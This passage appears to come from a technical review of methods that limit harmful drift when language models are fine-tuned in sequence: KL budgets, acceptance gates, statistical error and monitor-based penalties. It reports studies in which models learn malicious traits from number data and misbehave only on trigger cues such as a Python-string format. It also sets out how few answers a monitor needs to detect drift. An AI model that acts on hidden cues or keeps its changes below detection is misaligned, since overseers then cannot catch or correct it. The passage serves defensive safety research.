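In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics but also began confirming wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. To counter this, the researchers used examples in which an assistant corrected false claims about capitals. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, but results varied widely across six runs. Only examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy about common divisors. A small set of alignment questions may therefore help preserve good behaviour on the subjects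 it covers but do little on others.

This limitation would apply equally to a gate, but a gate has the advantage that its questions never enter the training data. A model trained on 300 examples can learn to behave well on them without behaving well elsewhere. A gate uses its questions only to choose among a few scale factors, which leaves much less opportunity to overfit to them.

#### A limit on one trait

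If a developer knows which trait to worry about, limiting movement towards that trait alone may interfere less with learning the task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied models that pick up a trait from apparently meaningless data. A teacher model instructed to be malicious writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them starts giving malicious answers. Liu and colleagues scored how far the student had moved towards the trait, based on the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. They penalised only movement beyond a set range, using the square of the excess, much as Ning and colleagues did for internal features. Malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

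*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a less targeted method, a KL penalty that weakens during training. The penalty suppressed hidden traits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. Unlike the limit on a single direction, this method does not require the developer to name the trait. A model limited in a single direction might also develop the same behaviour in another way. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blocked the internal features behind emergent misalignment, but the misalignment later returned, apparently through other features.

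### A sturdier starting model

All these methods depend on whoever performs the next update. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead try to prepare the model beforehand, so that ordinary fine-tuning does less damage. Reinforcement learning normally maximises a model's average reward. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any updated model could have within a KL budget ρ. When ρ is small, this worst case is roughly

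average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

The formula allows a smaller fall in reward when a model already behaves well consistently. Suppose the reward is 1 for refusing a dangerous request and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.02 nats per answer. An update within that budget could lower a refusal rate of 95% to about 90%, but a rate of 99% only to about 96%. Pinsker's inequality, which does not depend on the starting rate, would allow a fall of ten percentage points in both cases.

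To find a realistic budget, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned several safety-trained models, most with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematical word problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL from the starting model grew, but they fell less in larger models. At about 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) per token, helpfulness had dropped sharply in every model. Hoy and Celik's KL budgets of 0.5 and 0.7 bits are both higher than this. The two groups measured KL on different inputs, so the comparison is rough, but it adds to the doubt about whether those budgets are strict enough to protect general behaviour.

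Models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety behaviour after later fine-tuning than models trained with other methods. In a test without safety data, a model trained on mathematics with FRPO had 22% higher mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning on code than one trained with GRPO. FRPO could work together with a gate, since FRPO makes each unit of divergence less harmful and the gate limits how much divergence an update may use. However, FRPO protects only what its reward measures, and its budget applies to the average over prompts.

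### Serious changes that an average hides

Suppose an update changes the model's behaviour on only one prompt in 10,000. The original model answered that prompt with dangerous instructions once in 256 attempts, and the updated model does so every time. KL(updated ‖ original) for the prompt is log₂ 256, or 8 bits. The divergence is zero on the other 9,999 prompts, so the mean is 0.0008 bits, and the update would stay within every budget discussed so far.

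This calculation assumes that the test includes the affected prompt. A random sample of 100 prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including one like it, and a developer would need about 30,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%.

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to turn a budget for mean KL into a limit on the average rise in undesirable answers. For the example above, the limit is 1.7 percentage points. The true average rise is 0.01 points, but the model now fails on the affected prompt every time.

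Jung and colleagues use their budget to choose training examples before training starts. They estimate from gradients how a set of examples would change the model's answers on reference prompts, then select a set that should improve the target task while keeping the estimated drift within the budget. This reduced damage to the behaviours they had specified and gave competitive results on the target tasks.

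Rare failures of this kind occur. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a cue, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points.

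In another experiment, the training data consisted of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Fine-tuning on ordinary data afterwards did not reliably solve the problem either. Models trained first on insecure code could still misbehave in response to coding cues after further training on 10,000 examples of good conduct.

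Dubiński and colleagues did not measure KL, so their results do not prove that a KL budget would have missed these changes. But they raise a doubt about mixing in ordinary data, which performed best in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues. The method could have seemed more successful than it was because some misalignment shows only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Kaczér and colleagues asked each general question in three formats, which may have revealed some of this misalignment.

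An easy precaution for a gate is to add the format, vocabulary or subject of the new training data, which the developer already knows, to some of the retention questions. If a model has just been trained on Python files, for instance, the gate should also check whether it still refuses dangerous requests when the answer has to be a Python string.

#### Averages over behaviours

Averaging over kinds of behaviour can hide changes too. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different rates of the individual behaviours. A developer who tracked only the overall rate could accept an update that made a model less abusive but more deceptive.

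Separate limits for each behaviour would help, as would HERD's practice of using the worst group of questions instead of the mean. A developer could also count the individual prompts that exceed a limit. All of these still require reliable measurement, and rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the grader and the cutoff for a harmful answer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a case where a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the effect, and it disappeared when the lengths matched.

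### Small divergence and large changes in value

A small KL divergence limits how much the probability of an outcome can change, but not how much the outcome matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trains on a reward that is a learned estimate of what people value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if this reward has a heavy tail under the original model, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, then another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. When errors in the estimate cause the heavy tail, that high reward can come with no improvement in what people value.

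An example shows how this works. Suppose the original model's answers have a reward above t with probability e^(−√t), which gives an average reward of 2. A new model behaves in the same way, except that it gives answers with a reward above t more often, with probability 10/t. These answers alone add at least 10 to the average. The cost in KL(new ‖ original) is roughly

(10/t) · log[ (10/t) / e^(−√t) ]

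For t = 10,000, this is about 0.09 nats, and for t = 1,000,000, it is 0.01. The extreme answers become rarer as t grows, which lowers the KL faster than their falling probability under the original model raises it. If the original probability were e^(−t), a light tail, the KL would stay near 10 nats.

The same arithmetic applies to harm as to reward. An update could make a model cause enormous harm once in 100,000 answers while adding almost no KL divergence. A divergence budget can limit the change in a refusal rate, because the rate lies between 0 and 1, but it cannot limit expected harm when the worst outcomes are bad enough.

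Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them, and they consider other outcomes more likely under an ordinary KL penalty. The learned reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. For light-tailed errors, they prove that a KL penalty can lead to good results, but only if the errors are independent of true value, which they doubt is true in practice.

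Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers that have become much more likely. The version of order 2 is

log Σ p(x)² / q(x), summed over all answers x

where p is the new model and q the original. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 10,000, KL is 0.09 nats but this divergence is about 86. With t = 1,000,000 it is over 900, so any reasonable budget would exclude both models. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the rise in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails that includes this one. In their experiments, Rényi penalties also kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did. They had to create the heavy tails artificially or attack the reward model, because common reward models seemed to have light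 tails on ordinary prompts.

Rényi divergence would be harder for a gate to estimate from sampled answers, since a single rare answer can determine almost the whole value. It also addresses rare answers to a given prompt, not rare prompts. In the earlier example of one affected prompt in 10,000, the Rényi divergence on that prompt is 8 bits, the same as KL, and the average over all prompts is again 0.0008 bits. Zhang and colleagues' training guarantee requires the budget to hold for every prompt separately.

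## Loss that accumulates over many accepted updates, and error in the acceptance test

Even if every update stays within its budget, a long sequence of updates can remove most of an ability. When Sun and colleagues removed HERD's reference to the original model, drift from the original kept growing. Under Hoy and Celik's limit of 0.7 bits, the final models were 1.56 bits per token from the original. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) work out how much loss an acceptance rule allows over a sequence of updates, and how much more results from errors in the test scores.

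The theory was written for systems that improve by repeatedly editing a prompt while the weights stay fixed. A procedure proposes a new version, and a rule decides whether it replaces the current one. The proofs use only the versions' test scores, so they apply equally to a sequence of fine-tuned models.

### The parts of an acceptance rule

The developer sorts the test questions into categories, such as arithmetic, refusals and company policy, and scores each version by its share of correct answers in each category. The rule then has four settings:

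- The tolerance, η, is how far a category's score may fall below its reference.
- The reference is the category's score in the current version, its score in the starting version, or the best score it has reached so far.
- The margin, τ, is the smallest rise in the average score that justifies a replacement.
- The evaluation data are the questions themselves, which may be new each time or the same throughout, and which the proposing procedure may or may not see.

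A candidate replaces the current version if it meets both conditions:

candidate's average − current version's average ≥ τ

candidate's score in category c ≥ reference for c − η, for every category c

In these terms, Hoy and Celik's accuracy gate has one category, no margin and a tolerance of 7 or 10 points. Its reference is almost certainly the current version.

The margin guards against replacing a version with one that scored better only by chance. In one of Hamm and Zhang's tests, a rule without a margin accepted 120 edits to an already good prompt, and 54 of them brought no real gain. The true average fell by more than two points at some stage in seven of ten runs without a margin, and in none with a margin of one standard error.

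### Moving and fixed references

Suppose for now that the scores are exact. If the reference is the current version, each accepted update can lower a category by at most η. After k accepted updates, that gives

score after k updates ≥ starting score − kη

With a tolerance of 7 points, eight accepted updates can lower a score by up to 56 points in total, even while the average rises. For example, a model might start at 90 on old facts and 10 on new ones, with each update lowering the old score by 7 and raising the new one by 11. The average rises by 2 each time, so a rule with a 7-point tolerance and a 2-point margin accepts all eight updates. The model ends at 34 on old facts and 98 on new ones, and its average has risen from 50 to 66.

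If the reference is the starting version, every accepted version must score at least 83 on old facts. The first update scores exactly 83 and passes. The second would lower the score to 76, so the rule rejects it. Because the threshold stays at 83, the total loss is at most 7 points however many updates follow.

A margin alone does little to protect a single category. The average cannot exceed 100, so a model that starts at 50 can pass a 2-point margin at most 25 times. But 25 losses of 7 points in one category would total 175 points, more than the category's entire score.

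The starting version is a poor reference for anything the model learns later. If the model knew 10% of the new product names at the start and 90% after the March update, a later update could take it back to 3% and still pass. Using the best score so far as the reference prevents this, because a version at most 7 points below the best score is also at most 7 points below every earlier version. Developers who fine-tune sequentially usually want this protection. A simpler rule would fix each task's reference at the model's score just after learning it.

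The argument only partly carries over to a KL budget. A limit on divergence from the original model still holds for every accepted version. If the reference moves with each update, however, the total divergence after k updates can exceed kη, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Drift also has no "best level" to preserve.

### Tests with prompts and simulations

Hamm and Zhang tried the rules on a prompt-editing loop. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, answered six kinds of generated problem, including sums, common multiples and simple geometry, and rewrote its own prompt after seeing its mistakes. Each run had 50 decisions. The researchers counted a category as lost if its score on a separate test ever fell more than 20 points below its starting score.

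| Category check | Runs that lost a category | Gain in average, points |
|---|---|---|
| None, reused questions, no margin | 7 of 15 | 44 |
| None, fresh questions, margin | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Against current version | 0 of 15 | 34 |
| Against starting version | 0 of 15 | 37 |
| Against best level | 0 of 15 | 34 |

Without a category check, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point. With a check against either fixed reference (the starting version or the best level), none of 30 did. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so testing only the final prompt would have missed every loss.

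This experiment supports checking categories separately, but it doesn't show whether a fixed reference is better than a moving one. Comparing edits with the current version worked just as well as comparing them with a fixed one, but only about four edits per run passed the check, too few for small losses to add up. The researchers had also picked tasks that conflict, and 66 of 100 proposed edits raised the average while lowering some category by more than five points.

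The difference between references appears in longer simulations. Hamm and Zhang simulated three kinds of system with six categories each: a set of skills that edits switch on or off, a system tuned by small random steps, and a list of rules. Each run had 300 decisions and a 5-point tolerance. The table below covers the case where improvements in one category often hurt others. Each cell gives the share of runs that lost a category, then the gain in average score in points.

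| Category check | Skill set | Small steps | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% / 12 | 27% / 35 | 25% / 10 |
| Against current version | 58% / 8 | 20% / 35 | 24% / 10 |
| Against starting version | 0% / 2 | 1% / 31 | 1% / 5 |
| Against best level | 0% / 2 | 0% / 23 | 0% / 3 |

After only 100 decisions, the current-version rule had lost a category in 15%, 8% and 5% of runs, so the damage grew with the length of the sequence, as the proof suggests it can. Better measurement did not prevent large losses. With 20,000 questions per category and a strict margin, the largest loss in any run was 50 points when updates were compared with the current version and 7 points when they were compared with the starting version.

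The bound also applies to fine-tuning, but these figures come from prompts and toy systems, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a fine-tuned model would lose a category or how much learning a fixed reference would prevent. Weight updates may conflict more or less than prompt edits do, and later training may be less likely to repair a loss.

### Fewer accepted updates, and stalling

Using a stricter reference can only lead to more rejections. Any candidate that passes the best-level check also passes the starting-level check, because the best level is never lower than the starting level. In simulations of the small-steps system, checking against the starting version reduced the gain from 35 points to 31, which seems worthwhile because it avoided nearly all the losses. For the skill set, the gain fell from 12 points to 2.

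A sequence stalls when every useful update would take some category too far below its reference. In the skill-set simulation, the starting-version rule stalled immediately, accepting no updates even with exact scores. A moving reference avoids some stalls because it doesn't hold the model to its earlier performance, and it is unsafe for the same reason.

Bundling several edits into one candidate can help because a later edit may repair what an earlier one broke. In the rule-list simulation, a procedure that tried four drafts at each of ten steps before submitting anything raised the starting-version rule's gain from 5 points to 29. A fine-tuning team could test two or three updates together when one fails alone, or add replay to the training data and try again.

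Some losses are intended. If a shop changes its return period from 14 days to 30, a correct update has to lower the score on questions whose stored answer is 14 days. A fixed reference would always reject that update. The developer has to correct the stored answers first and record the change, so that repeated exceptions don't gradually weaken the protection.

### How much error a test score contains

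Real scores come from a limited number of questions. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error without assuming anything about how hard they are. For n independent questions, the probability that a measured score differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

2·e^(−2nε²)

Comparing two versions gives two chances of error, so the probability that either score is off by more than ε is at most twice this. Setting it to 5% and solving for ε gives

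ε = √(ln 80 / 2n)

The formula gives an error of 21 percentage points with 50 questions and about 5 points with 1,000. Hoy and Celik's gate has roughly five questions at the second update, which gives an error of 66 points, and roughly 35 at the eighth, which gives 25 points. A 7-point budget is far smaller than all of these errors except the one for 1,000 questions.

The error enters the fixed-reference bound twice. The starting version's measured score may be too low by ε, the rule then allows a further drop of η, and the candidate's measured score may be too high by ε. So the true loss is at most

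η + 2ε

Hamm and Zhang give an example in which the tolerance and both measurement errors reach their limits. A category starts with a true score of 80% but a measured score of 75%. A candidate has a true score of 68% but a measured score of 73%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the candidate just passes, although the true loss is 12 points. The measurement error of 2ε is added only once across all updates because the reference is fixed, whereas each acceptance could add its own error if the reference moved.

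For the bound to hold with 95% confidence over eight decisions, each decision can carry only an eighth of the 5% risk. The error then rises to 25 points with 50 questions and about 6 with 1,000. With a 7-point tolerance, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 58 points with 50 questions and 18 with 1,000. The fixed reference is still the right choice with 50 questions, but the guarantee is very weak.

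Searching for a scale factor slightly increases the error, because an update has more chances to pass by luck. The five-trial search in Hoy and Celik's gate can reach 31 different scales. Counting the full update and the reference, 33 versions need accurate scores, which raises the error for 50 questions from 21 points to 27.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires scores with known bounds, such as 0 and 1. Token-level KL has no upper bound, so a KL gate can use the inequality only if the developer caps the values, and a cap would hide the extreme changes that matter most.

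#### Fewer questions with paired answers

The formula is pessimistic because it treats the two scores separately. The question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends needs fewer questions, since only the answers that change provide information. Suppose an update turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, leaving the overall score unchanged. By the usual normal approximation, about 130 questions would give an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the loss is below 7 points.

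That test requires evidence that an update is harmless. Hoy and Celik's gate instead accepts an update unless the measured loss exceeds the budget, which is much easier to satisfy with a small test. A cautious developer could accept an update only when the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is within the budget, but with five questions almost no update would pass.

### What selection does to the scores

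The test understates the loss, on average, for the updates that pass it. If an update's true loss is 12 points, the budget is 7 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, the update passes about one time in six. When it passes, its measured loss averages about 4 points, 7.6 less than the true loss.

The same thing happens when a developer picks the best of several candidates. If four are equally good and each score has an independent error of 5 points, the winner will look about 5 points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang measured the true accuracy on a separate set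 of 600 questions.

After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A developer who reports the gate's own scores as proof of retention is likely to overstate retention in the same way, especially with few questions.

Hu and Tang found that scoring only the first and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average. A single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points, so an audit this small can detect a greatly overstated gain but cannot confirm a small one.

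Lucky scores cause a different problem when they become references. If a version measures 5 points too high, accurately measured candidates may fail to match its score, and a best-level reference retains the luckiest score of the whole run. Hamm and Zhang reduced this effect in their experiments by placing each reference one standard error below the measured score.

### Reusing the questions

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the candidate existed before anyone drew the questions. Reusing questions breaks this assumption, because earlier results on them determined which updates the model now contains. Using fresh questions for every decision solves the problem but is expensive.

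The cost of reuse is modest if the training procedure learns only whether each candidate passed. Eight yes-or-no decisions have at most 2⁸ = 256 possible histories. For any one history, the candidates no longer depend on the questions, so the ordinary bound applies, and dividing the permitted risk among all 256 covers whichever history occurs. With 1,000 questions, this raises the error over eight decisions from about 6 points to 8. (Hamm and Zhang's general formula is looser, and a gate that also chooses a scale has more possible histories.)

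The protection fails if training can use the test questions. When the simulated editor could memorise answers to them, 68% of runs lost a category under a rule with the starting version as its reference but no margin, almost as many as under a rule with no category check. When the questions were hidden, almost no runs under the first rule lost a category. HERD trains on its retention questions, so a final accept-or-reject test for HERD would need a different set. Hoy and Celik's gate is less exposed to this problem because SEAL writes its training notes from the new passage alone.

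#### Evidence from SAGE

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for edits to the written instructions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The test compares the agent's answers to the same tasks under the current and edited instructions. It counts wins, which are tasks solved only with the edit, and losses, which are tasks solved only without it. An edit is accepted only if there are too many wins to plausibly be luck and the losses are below a set share of the tasks already solved. The developer can also make each loss count for more than a win.

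If wins and losses were equally likely, an edit would get eight wins and no losses by chance once in 256 trials, so an edit with that result passes at the 5% level. An edit with five wins and three losses does not pass, because a result at least that good would occur by chance 36% of the time. A rule based only on the average would accept both edits.

On five benchmarks with four models, edits accepted by the average-score rule broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent had been solving. SAGE reduced this rate in 19 of 20 comparisons and matched it in the other, with no broken tasks in 13 of the 20. SAGE also had the higher final score in every comparison, by 8.7 points on average, so accepting almost no edits would not explain its lower rate of broken tasks.

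Hu and Tang got a less encouraging result. A similar paired test lowered their loops' accuracy by 7 and 12 points on one task, and none of the rules they tried reliably beat accepting whatever scored best. Their weak starting instructions left a lot to gain, but with 16 questions an edit needs at least five wins and no losses to pass at the 5% level, so a strict test rejects many real improvements. SAGE's largest benefits came where the ordinary rule did the most damage. Together these results suggest that statistical gates are more dependable for preventing losses than for improving the final score.

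SAGE also limits losses relative to a moving reference. With a 5% cap, an agent that solves 100 tasks could lose 40 of them over eight accepted edits, even if each edit increased the total number it solves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error guarantee covers a single comparison, not a whole run, because the gate reuses its questions.

### Setting a limit by what a monitor could detect

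None of these rules specifies how large a drift budget or how strong a penalty should be, and developers set most penalty coefficients by trial and error. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a coefficient from how quickly an observer could tell the updated model from the original.

Their monitor reads answers one at a time. For each, it adds log(p_updated/p_reference) to a running total, using the two models' probabilities for the whole answer, and raises an alarm when the total reaches log(1/α). The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. If the answers come from the updated model, the total grows on average by KL(updated ‖ reference) per answer. This gives

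expected answers before an alarm ≈ log(1/α) / KL

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3 nats. An update with a divergence of 0.02 nats per answer would take about 150 answers to detect. At Hoy and Celik's limit of 0.7 bits per token, a single 20-token answer would usually be enough.

Now suppose the updated model earns a reward for each answer until the alarm sounds. The total is the reward per answer times the number of answers, so the best update has the highest ratio of reward to KL. A tiny update would always win on this measure, because for small changes the gain in reward grows with the square root of KL. Harris and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a minimum worthwhile gain, ρ, and maximising

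(gain − ρ) / KL

If β is the highest possible ratio of gain − ρ to KL, no update can make gain − ρ − β·KL greater than zero, and the best update makes it exactly zero. That update is therefore the optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. To find β, the developer trains with a trial value and computes gain − ρ − β·KL using that value. The trial value is too low if the result is positive and too high if it is negative. Each further training run halves the range that could contain β.

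The method still requires judgement, because the penalty coefficient β depends on the minimum gain ρ, which the developer must choose. However, ρ is easier to discuss than β, which is obscure. If the gain is proportional to √KL, the ratio is highest when the gain is 2ρ. For a model that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a minimum gain of 5 points leads to an update that gains about 10 points, with a divergence of 0.02 nats per answer and β = 2.5.

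In small experiments, Harris and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B to write longer continuations of a single prompt, "Once upon a time", with coherence as the ability to preserve. The coefficients their method chose gave a reasonable compromise between length and coherence, while a search over preset values using the same amount of compute often gave results nearer the extremes. Each model received only one update, with no sequence of tasks, so the experiments demonstrate the idea more than they test it as a defence against forgetting.

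A gate could use the detection formula to set its budget. A developer who wants an update to remain undetected for about 1,000 answers at a 5% false-alarm rate would set the budget at 0.003 nats per answer. But detectability is a poor measure of harm, since a harmless change of style is easier to detect than a dangerous failure on a rare prompt.

The choice of reference model also affects how many answers a monitor needs to detect drift. If ten small updates move a model in the same direction, and it takes 1,000 answers to distinguish each version from the one before, it takes only about ten answers to distinguish the last version from the original. This is because the total change is ten times as large, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.
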